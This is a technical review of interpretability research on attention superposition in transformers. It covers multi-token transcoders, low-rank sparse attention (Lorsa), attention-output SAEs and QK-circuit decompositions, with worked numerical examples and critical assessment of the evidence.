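Jermyn and colleagues then tried something easier, which takes the original attention patterns as given and learns only how to combine them. A multi-token transcoder reads the residual stream at every position in a text and predicts the attention layer's output. Each of its features has three parts:

1. The encoder, a direction e_k, measures how strongly feature k is present at each source position j. This works as in an SAE: f_k(j) = ReLU(e_k · x_j + b_k).
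2. The head loading vector has one number ℓ_kh for each original head h. It mixes the heads' attention patterns into a pattern for this feature alone, Σ_h ℓ_kh A^h_ij, which carries the feature's strength from source positions to position i.
3. The decoder, a direction d_k, determines what the feature writes when it arrives.

The predicted output is the sum over all features:

ô_i = Σ_k d_k Σ_j (Σ_h ℓ_kh A^h_ij) f_k(j)

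Suppose a feature has strength 2 at one earlier position, where head 1 puts a weight of 0.6 and head 2 a weight of 0.3. If the feature's loadings on these heads are 0.5 and 1, its own attention weight is 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.6, so it arrives with strength 1.2 and adds 1.2 d_k to the output. Loadings can also be negative. The transcoder has an extra "head" that always attends to the current token, so it can represent computation that doesn't move information between positions. Another version predicted the residual stream after the whole layer, so a feature could combine computation from attention and the MLP.

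The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features and found many features with clean attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Another tracked negative sentiment that was about to be reversed, and changed sign after the reversal. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction, and several of these features often had nearly identical loadings. A common but unexplained type of feature attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which might detect changes from one token to the next.

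To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second kind of transcoder in which each feature could use only one head. At the same error, its L0 was usually two to four times as high. Its features also looked worse and much more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues called the result a "moderate update" towards attention superposition, partly because multi-token transcoders combine attention patterns in the same way as the toy model with five attention features.

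### What the single-head comparison measures

Restricting each feature to one head was almost guaranteed to worsen the transcoder's performance, so only the size of the drop is informative. A transcoder that can use any combination of heads can also use just one, so unless training fails, it can't do worse than the restricted version. The sparsity penalty also doesn't discourage using extra heads, because it applies to the strengths of the features and not to their head loadings.

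The algebra gives one way to interpret the size. If a feature loads on three heads, three single-head features with the same encoder can reproduce it exactly:

d_k Σ_h ℓ_kh Σ_j A^h_ij f_k(j) = Σ_h (ℓ_kh d_k) Σ_j A^h_ij f_k(j)

Each term on the right is a feature bound to one head, and all three are active whenever the original feature is. A single-head transcoder with enough features therefore needs at most the original L0 times the average number of heads per active feature. If it needs two to four times the original L0, the active features in the unrestricted transcoder must use at least two to four heads on average. But if the single-head transcoder had too few features to hold all the copies, part of the increase in L0 is due to that shortage.

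The comparison detects features that need a mixture of different attention patterns, not just cases where several heads contribute to the same output. If two heads had identical attention patterns, a single-head feature could use either pattern and write the heads' combined output, so there would be no penalty.

A mixture of patterns is still not superposition. A single-head transcoder would do badly on the earlier example of two heads that share two factors with different rates of decay. Counting the transcoder's features cannot establish a surplus of attention features either, because the researchers chose the number of features, and many one-dimensional features share a single job such as copying.

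Training both kinds of transcoder on a layer built to perform exactly one job per head would show how large the penalty is without superposition. Jermyn and colleagues did not report such a control. Their result is reasonable evidence that a layer's computation is easier to describe with mixtures of heads than with single heads, but whether the layer contains more attention features than heads remains open.

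### Are "where" and "what" learned together?

The definition of an attention feature pairs a condition on where to attend with what to move. Models may have no such pairs. A head might move whatever features are at the position it attends to, in which case it would make more sense to list the features and the attention patterns separately.

Jermyn and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they moved each ordinary SAE feature through the single head that moved it most in a given text, and compared the results with transcoder features on the same texts. The transcoder features looked somewhat cleaner, which the researchers regarded as weak evidence that the two conditions are coupled. The comparison was not entirely even, because a transcoder feature could use several heads, while an SAE feature could change heads from one text to another.

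In the second test, they trained an encoder only to reconstruct activations, as in an SAE, and then trained a single-head transcoder's head loadings and decoder on top of it, so the encoder could not adapt to what attention moves. The resulting features were much harder to interpret than those of an ordinary single-head transcoder, and many attended broadly or had several unrelated uses. The combined model did somewhat better at very low L0, where errors were large, and about as well or worse elsewhere. This is better evidence for coupling because both models had one head per feature. It suggests that the best features for describing attention differ from those for describing activations, though it doesn't show that each feature has its own fixed attention pattern inside the model.

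The researchers also asked how much information one attention feature moves. A skip-trigram needs only one dimension of an OV circuit, while copying needs many. If these are distinct kinds of behaviour, transcoder features with similar head loadings should form many small clusters for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. Some clusters had a recognisable theme, such as delimiters, position within a sentence, or induction in code. But when the researchers used k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups, the cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, with no sign of two populations. This held as the number of groups varied over many orders of magnitude.

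Jermyn and colleagues concluded that attention features may form a continuum, from those that move a single fact to those that move large parts of the residual stream. The absence of two clear populations counts against a simple division into skip-trigrams and copying, but the power law is harder to interpret. Cluster size measures the number of transcoder features for an attention pattern, which may depend on how often a behaviour occurs in the training data as well as on how many dimensions it uses. If the continuum is real, there may be no natural way to count attention features, which would complicate the hypothesis that models have more of them than heads.

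### Attention features across layers

A model could also spread an attention feature over heads in different layers, which a transcoder trained on one layer would miss. Jermyn and colleagues looked for such features with attention value SAEs, which reconstruct the value vectors of many heads joined end to end. They trained one SAE on layer 4, one on layer 10 and one on both together. These two layers had the model's clearest induction heads.

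At the same error, the two-layer SAE needed about half the combined L0 of the two separate SAEs. The researchers considered this significant evidence of attention representations that span layers. They also clustered the two-layer SAE's features by how strongly each involved the different heads, and again found a power law.

A more ordinary explanation for the lower L0 is that the two layers share features. Because layers only add to the residual stream, the vector that layer 10 reads still contains the one that layer 4 read, apart from anything that later layers have cancelled. Suppose each separate SAE uses n features on a token, and s of these describe the same property in both layers. The separate SAEs then have a combined L0 of 2n, but a joint SAE can use only 2n − s. If nearly all the features are shared, this is about n, or half. The reduction would appear even if the heads in the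 two layers attended to different places for unrelated reasons, provided that both read properties such as "this token is a surname".

An attention value SAE takes values as input before the heads move them, so it doesn't use attention patterns. The experiment is therefore good evidence that heads in the two layers have access to much of the same information, but weak evidence that the layers share attention features. The saving may also be unusually large because the two chosen layers have similar heads.

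Some more direct evidence comes from the outputs of attention layers. Jermyn and colleagues found that letting an SAE's features write to the outputs of several layers improved the tradeoff between error and L0, and made attribution graphs somewhat simpler. A stronger test would be to let each multi-token transcoder feature mix attention patterns from several layers, then restrict it to one layer. The researchers suggested building transcoders that span layers but had not yet done so.

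### SAEs on attention outputs

The simplest tool in this family is an SAE trained on an attention layer's output at one position. Training it doesn't require attention patterns and can use single tokens instead of whole texts. Jermyn and colleagues found that most features from these SAEs were interpretable, including some for induction and succession. Adding the features to attribution graphs showed which layer and position moved a piece of information. This helped less than they had expected, because one could often guess the attention features from the rest of the graph.

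SAEs trained on attention outputs have revealed details that studying whole heads had missed. In GPT-2 small, earlier work on the indirect-object task had found that induction heads send a signal about the position of the repeated name, but had not identified what the signal was. An SAE on layer 5 suggested that it records whether the name's first occurrence came before or after "and". The researchers then replaced the outputs of two layers with outputs from altered texts. About 93% of the model's preference for the correct name remained when these texts had different names and extra words but kept the order around "and". About 43% remained when the only change was to replace "and" with "alongside". Three features carried most of the signal in layer 5, and they came mainly from one induction head, whose attention pattern would have looked like plain induction in every case.

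As evidence of attention superposition, He and colleagues cite two studies in which several heads jointly produced a single attention-output feature. But a layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so any head whose output isn't perpendicular to the direction that detects a feature contributes something to it. Heads that do the same job, or divide one job between them, would also contribute jointly. The heads' contributions also vary from text to text, so the features have no fixed assignment to heads. These SAEs are useful for showing what a layer writes but reveal little about how its heads divide the work.

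### Lorsa: thousands of one-dimensional heads

He and colleagues at OpenMOSS returned to the idea of a wide attention layer and got it to train. Their method is low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. Unlike a multi-token transcoder, it learns its own queries and keys. At each position i, it works as follows:

1. Each Lorsa head h computes an attention pattern A^h from queries, keys and a softmax, like an ordinary head.
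2. Its value at each source position is a single number, v_j = w_v · x_j.
3. It averages these numbers with its attention weights, z_i = Σ_j A^h_ij v_j. The result is the head's activation.
4. The layer keeps the K heads with the largest activations and discards the rest.
5. Each remaining head writes its activation along one fixed direction w_o, and the layer adds the results together.

Each Lorsa head has a one-dimensional OV circuit, so it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. The only training objective is to match the original layer's output. The researchers trained a Lorsa layer for every layer of two language models, sampling from 800 million tokens of text for each.

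| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Query and key dimension | 64 | 128 |
| Lorsa heads active per token (K) | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters in the original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters in Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa is closer to ordinary attention than one might expect from its number of heads. In Pythia-160M, each group of 64 Lorsa heads shares the same query and key weights and therefore one attention pattern. Lorsa has 500 to 1,000 times as many heads as the original layer, but only eight times as many attention patterns. As He and colleagues point out, each group is almost the same as an ordinary head with a head dimension of 64, except that only some of its dimensions are active on each token.

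Many of the Lorsa heads have narrow functions. Pythia-160M has separate heads for induction on "you", on "ve" and on last names, and others that form abbreviations or go from one number to the next. In Llama-3.1-8B, six heads fetch the operands of "36 + 62 =". Of the three for the first operand, one responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 activates all three. Other heads attend from all later tokens in a sentence to words on a single topic, such as the presidency.

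To measure interpretability, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write a one-sentence explanation of each Lorsa head from the examples that activated it most strongly. GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict the head's behaviour on new text, half of it chosen at random. They repeated the test on features from attention-output SAEs of equal size, with 100 heads or features in each group. In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons on Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six, significantly lower in three, and tied in the other 15, so Lorsa heads are about as interpretable as SAE features by this measure. Both scored lower in later layers.

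### How many original heads does a Lorsa head use?

He et al. traced each Lorsa head in Pythia-160M back to the original heads. They expressed each original head's output as a combination of Lorsa outputs, averaged the contributions over more than a million tokens, and counted how many original heads were needed to account for over 90% of each Lorsa head.

The main text of the Lorsa paper reports that about 25% of Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads, but the detailed breakdown puts the share at about half. About half of the Lorsa heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and an eighth from more than three. The 25% figure matches the share that needed three or more. The count also depends on the cut-off, since a Lorsa head that gets 89% of its output from one original head counts as spread over two.

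Redundancy is a bigger problem here than in the single-head comparison, because the method traces outputs rather than attention patterns. For example, the Lorsa head for induction on "you" came almost equally from heads 5.0 and 5.7 (both in layer 5), and both are induction heads by the researchers' own measurements. Two heads that do the same job and each write half of the answer would give this result, but so would two heads that share many different jobs in superposition.

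Splitting copying into one-dimensional pieces also affects this count. He and colleagues describe the separate heads for "you", "ve" and surnames as cleaner, finer-grained versions of known heads, which is an advantage for many purposes. But if these heads are fragments of one rule, counting how many original heads each fragment uses doesn't show whether the model has more units than heads.

The attribution shows that about half of the outputs a person would want to explain separately belong to a single head, but many don't. A researcher who studies one head at a time will therefore often see only part of a mechanism in this model, whether the cause is superposition, redundancy or an arbitrary division of labour.

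### Query and key dimensions

He and colleagues would have preferred one-dimensional QK circuits too, since these would be easier to interpret. But the fit became much worse when they reduced the query and key dimension below the original 64, even though keeping the number of parameters fixed let them use more circuits. Using fewer sets of query and key weights than the original layer had heads also hurt the fit.

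This suggests that choosing where to attend depends on many dimensions even when the information moved has only one. In induction, for example, a head has to distinguish a token from thousands of others to recognise that it has occurred before, and a comparison along one direction can't do that. Jermyn and colleagues had similar difficulty with QK diagonalization, their method for rebuilding attention patterns from one-dimensional query and key features. Because every Lorsa circuit has the same size, the worse average fit could come from a minority of features that need many dimensions, so these results don't show that every attention feature needs 64.

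In a related experiment that is more relevant to superposition, He and colleagues trained three versions of Lorsa. The query and key weights started out random in the first, started as copies of the original model's in the second, and stayed fixed as copies in the third. The versions left 11.3%, 11.2% and 12.4% of the output's variance unexplained, respectively. In the fixed version, every Lorsa head has to use the attention pattern of one original head, much like the single-head transcoder. This increased the unexplained variance by only about a tenth compared with the other two versions.

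This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's penalty of two to four times the L0, because the two measures are different. He et al. compared errors at the same number of active units, whereas Jermyn et al. compared numbers of active units at the same error. Adding units to a sparse dictionary usually brings diminishing returns, so a small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in L0. Lorsa also can't give one unit a mixture of patterns, so even its best version lacks the freedom that the unrestricted transcoders had. Still, Lorsa did nearly as well with the original heads' attention patterns as with new ones.

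### Inactive heads and unexplained output

Most of Lorsa's heads were never active, and the same was true of the features in attention SAEs. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, traced at least part of the problem to the small number of directions in which attention layers write. They measured this with the effective rank. If p_k is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of them all, then

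effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k)

Four equal singular values have an effective rank of 4, but values in the proportions 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective rank of about 2.6. Attention outputs had an effective rank of around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of the attention output's dimensions were enough to recover 99% of its effect on the model's loss.

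Features that start in random directions can miss this smaller space and never become active. When Wang and colleagues initialised SAE features inside it and also changed the optimiser, the share of inactive features in a dictionary of one million fell from 87% to below 1%. A similar initialisation sharply reduced the number of inactive Lorsa heads and improved Lorsa's fit. But this method initialises each group of Lorsa heads from one original head, which might bias a new count of how many original heads each unit uses towards one.

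Wang and colleagues suggest that the effective rank is low because superposition makes the heads write in overlapping directions. Overlap would also result if several heads did the same job, or if a layer had less to write than it had room for. Wang and colleagues, who include several of Lorsa's developers, also state in the paper that sparse dictionary methods "do not constitute direct hypothesis tests of the superposition hypothesis". They meant superposition in general, but the caution applies equally to Lorsa and attention superposition.

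Lorsa also leaves part of the original output unexplained, usually more than an SAE of the same layer does. An SAE has the easier task because its input is the vector it has to reproduce. The two methods tend to fail on the same layers and tokens, and their errors point in similar directions. He and colleagues suspect that both miss something real, such as very rare features or ones that aren't sparse or linear. If so, the attention features that are hardest to describe would be missing from any count of units.

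Later work has mainly extended the method. OpenMOSS introduced "complete replacement models" in February 2026, according to the news page of *Llamascopium*, its library for training sparse dictionaries. These models replace the attention layers with Lorsa layers and the MLP layers with transcoders, both of which use sparse units. The graphs for Qwen3-1.7B hosted on Neuronpedia also list the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to a Lorsa head's attention. These additions make Lorsa more useful for tracing circuits, but they don't test whether the original heads were in superposition.

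### Evidence from other methods

No other group appears to have repeated Anthropic's single-head comparison. The closest independent evidence comes from the weight decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Its model is small, with 67 million parameters and four layers, but its method avoids one weakness of replacement layers. Instead of training a new layer to imitate the old one, it writes each of the model's own weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces:

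W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece has rank 1, and Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. A second network estimates which pieces matter on each token. Removing any combination of the pieces it rates as unimportant, in whole or in part, should leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. Training searches for the combination of removals that changes the predictions most, then adjusts the pieces to reduce that change.

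This rules out some misleading decompositions. For example, two large pieces that cancel each other could look unimportant if they were always removed together, but removing only one would reveal their effects. The pieces also add up to the real weights, so they are less likely to describe an algorithm that the model doesn't use. The paper reports that groups of pieces spanning several heads carry out interpretable computations. This is evidence from a different group, using a different method, that supports the view that heads are often the wrong unit. However, pieces span heads by default in this method, and the heads could again be sharing work without a surplus of features.

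One way to investigate redundancy is to see how much attention a model can do without. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training existing models of up to 7 billion parameters with a penalty on attention connections. This reduced the connections to about 0.4% of their original number while keeping the original loss. The result suggests that an ordinary model doesn't need much of its attention to perform as well as it does, so a unit that appears to use several heads may not depend on all of them. But the extra training changes the weights, and the sparse model may have learned to do the same work differently. Repeating the single-head comparison before and after such training would be informative. If the penalty for using a single head almost disappeared, most of the spread across heads was probably dispensable.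 A remaining penalty would be harder to explain as redundancy, because the model would still be mixing heads after losing nearly all of its spare connections.

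## How superposed features determine where a head attends

Feature superposition affects a head's attention scores even without attention superposition, when the head does its task without other heads. The head still reads residual streams in which features overlap, so its scores mix the features relevant to its task with whatever else is active at the query and key positions.

### Scores as sums over pairs of features

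Suppose feature a has strength z_a at the query position i, and feature b has strength y_b at the key position j. If the features describe both residual streams completely, then

x_i = Σ_a z_a u_a and x_j = Σ_b y_b u_b

Substituting these into s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j turns the score into a sum over pairs:

s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b z_a y_b G_ab, with G_ab = u_aᵀ W_QK u_b

G_ab is the amount the head adds to the attention score when feature a is in the query and feature b is in the key, both at strength 1. It depends on the head's weights and the feature directions, but not on the text.

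Say the query contains "title before a name" at strength 2 and "sad mood" at strength 1, and the key contains "first name" at strength 1.5 and "relative" at strength 1. If G is 1.2 for title and first name, 0.8 for title and relative, 0.1 for mood and first name, and −0.05 for mood and relative, the score is

3.6 + 1.6 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 5.3

Two of the four pairs account for almost all of it. If 100 features are active at each position, each score involves 10,000 pairs, so explaining how a head divides its attention over 1,000 positions would involve 10 million terms.

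These pair scores can't all vary independently. The head maps feature a to a query-side code W_Q u_a and feature b to a key-side code W_K u_b, and G_ab is the dot product of the two codes. If the head dimension is 128, each code is a list of 128 numbers, so the table G has a rank of at most 128. A dictionary of 10,000 features has 100 million pairs, but the codes contain only 2.56 million numbers in total, so raising the score of one pair will usually change the scores of others.

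### Interference between pairs

Chris Olah described this effect as weight superposition in a short note in Anthropic's May 2023 updates. The note concerns the weights between any two sets of superposed features, so it also applies to queries and keys. Let W\*_ab be the score that the head would ideally give to each pair. The natural way to store these ideal scores in one matrix is

W_QK = Σ_a Σ_b W\*_ab u_a u_bᵀ

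If the feature directions have length 1, the score the head actually gives to features c and d is

u_cᵀ W_QK u_d = Σ_a Σ_b W\*_ab (u_a · u_c)(u_b · u_d)

The interference between two pairs is therefore the overlap of their query features multiplied by the overlap of their key features. If these overlaps are 0.2 and 0.1, a wanted pair with a score of 1 adds only 0.02 to the score of the unwanted pair. But if the two pairs have the same query feature, the query overlap is 1 and the interference rises to 0.1. A head should therefore separate "title attends to name" more easily from "verb attends to subject" than from "title attends to date".

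Olah also noted that interference between weights can apparently help, whereas interference between features always seems to be harmful. For example, suppose a head should attend to names from both "Aunt" and "Uncle", and the two query features have an overlap of 0.3. Each rule then adds 0.3 to the other's score, which helps because both scores should be high.

### An estimate with random codes

Interference from one pair is small, but a score adds up a great many pairs. To estimate the total, suppose that each wanted pair has its own random code of length 1 in d dimensions, and that both of its features use this code. The head reads k features of strength 1 at each position, and exactly one pair matches. The match contributes 1. The other k² − 1 pairs each contribute the dot product of two unrelated random codes, which averages zero and has a variance of 1/d. These contributions are uncorrelated,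 so their variances add, and the standard deviation of the total interference is

√((k² − 1) / d)

| Features read at each position (k) | Interference, d = 64 | Interference, d = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 0.88 |

At d = 128 and k = 10, the interference is typically almost as large as the match. Reading out just one of the ten features is much easier, because only the other nine interfere and the typical error is 0.27. Matching is harder because the number of unwanted terms grows with the square of the number of features.

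Competition between positions makes this worse. Suppose the text has 1,000 other positions with no matching feature. The interference at each has a standard deviation of k/√d, where k is the number of features at each position, and the largest of 1,000 random values is usually a little over three standard deviations above the average. At d = 128 and k = 2, the highest wrong score would be about 0.57, so the match would nearly always score higher. At k = 10, the highest wrong score would be about 2.9, and the match would nearly always score lower. Multiplying all the scores by a constant could sharpen the head's attention, but it would also enlarge the interference.

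### How training can do better

Trained heads evidently find the right position among hundreds of others, so their codes must be better than random ones. One reason is that a head doesn't read every active feature at full strength. Suppose each position has 100 active features, and the head's subspace contains the matching pair, but the other 99 at each position point in random directions in the residual stream. Suppose also, for simplicity, that W_QK treats all the dimensions it reads equally. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions in the residual stream and 64 in each head, the typical interference is 1.15. For Llama 3.1-8B, which has 4,096 and 128, it is 0.35. If the Llama head read all 100 features at full strength, the interference would be 8.8.

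Training can also make the features a head needs perpendicular to the irrelevant ones, as it did in the toy model of Franco and colleagues. The timing in one run, which had four pairs of differing importance, suggests how this happened. The head's top singular vector settled on the most important pair's query feature by about step 1,500. The next singular vector moved into place by about step 4,000, and the second query feature then shifted abruptly to become perpendicular to the first. Franco and colleagues also proved that if the head's weights are fixed and the model is penalized for overlap, the best arrangement of the features is perpendicular.

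Training can reduce the average overlap only so far. If n wanted pairs each have a score of 1 and the table has rank d, the squares of all its entries must add up to at least n²/d. For 10,000 pairs and 128 dimensions, the typical size of an unwanted entry must then be at least 0.0878, and random codes already give 0.0884. So if a head has to recognise many more pairs than it has dimensions, training can't reduce the average overlap much below that of random codes, but it can change which features overlap. Features that rarely occur together can share a direction with little interference, and sharing a direction can be useful for features that call for the same behaviour.

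### Tracing scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues applied the expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku and called the terms QK attributions. They trained an SAE on the residual stream at each layer, replaced x_i and x_j with sums of its features, and ranked the resulting feature pairs by the size of their terms. The features don't reproduce the residual stream exactly, so some terms involve the leftover error. Other terms involve a bias, and all the terms together add up to the exact attention score.

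To decide which heads to examine, the researchers calculated how much each head contributed to each connection in an attribution graph. If a source feature has strength a and direction v at position j, and a target feature in the next layer has strength t and direction r at position i, head h contributes

a × t × A^h_ij × rᵀ W_OV^h v

They called these contributions head loadings. Unlike the head loadings in a multi-token transcoder, they vary from text to text. With SAEs at every layer, each connection crosses only one attention layer, which avoids the huge number of routes through several layers. However, this makes the connections through MLP layers nonlinear, so an explanation may hold only for the text under study.

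In the "Aunt Sally" example, the head loadings identified a small set of heads that moved "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", only where those heads' QK circuits read them, made the model predict generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the features helped the heads attend to the right position, since the intervention did not change the OV circuits' input.

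For the heads that connected "Sally" with the first "Aunt", the attention scores came mainly from "first name" features in the query and "title preceding a name" features in the key. This was more surprising, because in the textbook account of induction, each token attends to the one before it based on position. The researchers left position out of their analysis, so it may also have contributed.

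With a longer name, several feature pairs contribute to the same attention score. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". "Mary" features in the query interacted with "token after Mary" features in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" features on each side interacted with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were weak. A single rank-one rule couldn't produce this pattern. It would compute each term as a query strength times a key strength, so if both matching terms were large, at least one cross term would be large too. The heads therefore combined at least two separate interactions, and in fact more, in attending to the same word.

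### Heads that check whether things fit

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found concordance heads, which attended from the colour word to "banana" when the two matched, and discordance heads, which did so when they didn't. They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of a banana and compares it with the stated one.

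The heads moved fairly similar features from "banana" whether the color was "yellow" or "red", and the different answers came from the attention scores. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the scores of concordance heads and lowered those of discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" did the opposite. An attribution graph that added all the heads together would not have shown this.

To test this account, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in these heads' queries for the question about a yellow banana. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of even a single head of either kind could change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads required larger interventions, perhaps because failing any one of several checks is enough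 to make a statement wrong.

The same heads also seemed to check sums. For "18+5=23?", they attended from "23" to "5", and a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacted with the feature for "5". The researchers again found no clear sign that the model had first calculated the sum. The eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive for concordance heads and mostly negative for discordance heads, which fits the idea that they detect matches and mismatches respectively. It is unclear how many kinds of property these heads can check, or which features their OV circuits turn into a signal of correctness.

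In other cases, the features give only a partial explanation. For the question about the end of the Second World War, the heads generally tended to attend to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. But the researchers couldn't explain how the model had computed its "correct answer" features, because SAE error hid the inputs from other tokens.

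### Large terms that don't affect attention

QK attributions explain a single score, but where the head attends depends on how that score compares with the others. If a feature in the query interacts with something that every key contains and adds 3 to every score, that term could be the largest in the list of attributions for every position yet have no effect on the attention pattern. Kamath and colleagues list attributions for every position, but finding the competing positions that mattered still takes manual work.

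*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) suggests a simple way to separate some of the irrelevant terms. It splits each query into an average query q̄ and a part q′ specific to the token, and does the same for each key:

(q̄ + q′) · (k̄ + k′) = q̄ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ + q′ · k̄ + q′ · k′

The two terms that contain the average key k̄ are the same for every position the head could attend to, so they cancel in the softmax. The term q̄ · k′ reflects which tokens the head favours regardless of the query, and q′ · k′ reflects the match between particular tokens. In an example from one text, the interactions between active features were quite sparse, and one pair was much stronger than any other. This is encouraging, but one example is little evidence of how often a single pair dominates.

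Another approach, used in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), is to calculate the score for every pair of SAE features and apply a softmax to each row of the table, as if every feature were a separate token. This estimates how much attention one feature would give to another in a head, and helps find features that attract attention from many queries. In a real text, however, each position holds many features at once and most of the dictionary is absent, so the competition for attention may be very different.

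*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) looks for readable rules in GPT-2 small, such as "if feature q is active here and feature k was active earlier, this output feature will fire". It assumes that the key feature affecting a head's output also affects where the head attends, which may not be true. For example, a head could attend to a word because it is a name and then copy something else about it. The rules also work less well when attention depends on the balance between many positive and negative feature pairs, which the paper leaves to future work.

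The expansion also applies to weights instead of activations. With the weight decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the score becomes a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents, calculated separately for each distance between the two tokens. Adding up the contributions of selected pairs shows which part of an attention pattern they produce. This avoids errors from an SAE, but each pair's effect on attention still depends on the other pairs because of the softmax.

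### QK diagonalization

If an attention score depends on only a few pairs of features, it should be possible to learn those pairs directly. Jermyn and colleagues tried this with a method called QK diagonalization. They trained one encoder on a head's queries and another on its keys, and let each query feature interact only with the key feature of the same number. This reduces the table of pairs to its diagonal. The method adds up the contributions of all the features, applies the softmax, and compares the result with the head's original attention pattern.

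In the simplest version, each feature had rank 1, so it compared one direction in the query with one direction in the key. The researchers wanted a normalised error of about 0.25 or less with far fewer active features than the head had dimensions. The singular value decomposition already gives an exact answer with one term per dimension, so a method that needs 64 active features for a 64-dimensional head is no sparser. With rank-1 features, they struggled to find a set-up that met both the error and sparsity targets.

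About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the effect on the attention scores, however many features the researchers allowed. When they trained on single heads, most of the other features were never active. When they trained on several heads together, the other features were active, but half raised the scores and half lowered them, so their effects cancelled. Adding more features didn't improve the fit.

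Some induction features matched surnames, some matched syllables within words starting with C or K, and others matched words related to directions. Rank-1 features have to split a general matching rule into many pieces, which could explain why so few types of behaviour used so many features.

Jermyn and colleagues suspected that the restriction to rank 1 caused the problem, and moved on to features that compare several dimensions at once. A flaw in the training set-up was another possible cause, although a similar problem later arose with Lorsa.

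### Learning which pairs matter

Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, had allowed any query feature to interact with any key feature and then removed the pairs that didn't matter. They worked on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, in two steps:

1. They trained one sparse dictionary to produce queries and another to produce keys, each with 2,400 features. Training mainly rewarded the dictionaries for reproducing the layer's attention patterns.
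2. They calculated the score of every feature pair in each of the 12 heads, about 69 million numbers in all. They then trained a mask to remove as many pairs as possible while keeping the patterns accurate.

Only 14 to 20 features were active in each dictionary on an average token, so each score had roughly 200 to 400 possible feature pairs, far fewer than 10,000. After masking, 25,000 to 51,000 entries remained for a whole layer, less than 0.1% of the original table. The reconstructed attention patterns recovered almost all the performance the model lost when the researchers removed the original ones.

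The reduction is smaller than it sounds, because 80 to 95% of the features in both dictionaries were never active. If 120 to 480 features were active in each, they would form between 170,000 and 2.8 million entries over the 12 heads, and the mask would have kept between 1 and 30% of the entries that could matter. The result still suggests that attention uses fewer features than the residual stream contains. When the researchers tried to reproduce the queries and keys themselves, they needed about 16,000 features to get patterns of similar quality. Much of the variation in queries and keys apparently affects only scores that are already too low to matter.

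The surviving pairs also show why a strictly diagonal table may be the wrong form. In layer 10, a key feature for names received attention from a query feature active on prepositions and conjunctions, and from another active on titles. A diagonal table would have to store that key feature more than once. A frequently active query feature made several heads attend to the start-of-text token, which is a common way to keep a head inactive.

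Most of the pairs that Wynroe and Sharkey sampled seemed to make sense, but many features and pairs were very hard to interpret. They didn't fully tune the training and tested only one small model. The method has to calculate the whole table before removing anything, so it may not scale to much larger dictionaries.

### Contrastive covariances

Instead of learning all the features at once, one can look for the part of a head's QK circuit that handles one feature the researcher already has in mind. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues do this by collecting queries along with two sets of keys. In one set the chosen feature matches the query, and in the other it doesn't, while the other features stay the same. They then calculate

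ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

where E is the average over many examples. Anything that contributes equally in both cases cancels. The singular vectors of ΔC show which directions in the queries and keys carry the feature, and the number of sizeable singular values shows how many dimensions it uses.

The first test of the method used a single attention head trained to find one of 16 items by two hidden properties. When the head had more dimensions than the two properties needed in total, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each. When the head had too few, the properties shared dimensions and the method could no longer separate them. Some parts of one property then interacted with parts of the other. This is direct evidence that feature superposition can occur within a trained head's queries and keys, although the researchers deliberately gave the head too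 few dimensions.

The tests on language models used Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. In one task, the model was given a description of nine objects in nine lettered boxes and had to output which box held, for example, the jam. Earlier work had found that models can solve such tasks using either the order of the objects or the identity of the object. In Llama, nine heads attended to the right box at least 30% of the time. Order usually took up two or three dimensions in their queries and keys, and object identity took up nine or ten.

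Swapping either part between two boxes' keys moved some of the attention from one box to the other, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The heads in this model have 128 dimensions, so these two features don't have to overlap and leave plenty of room for others.

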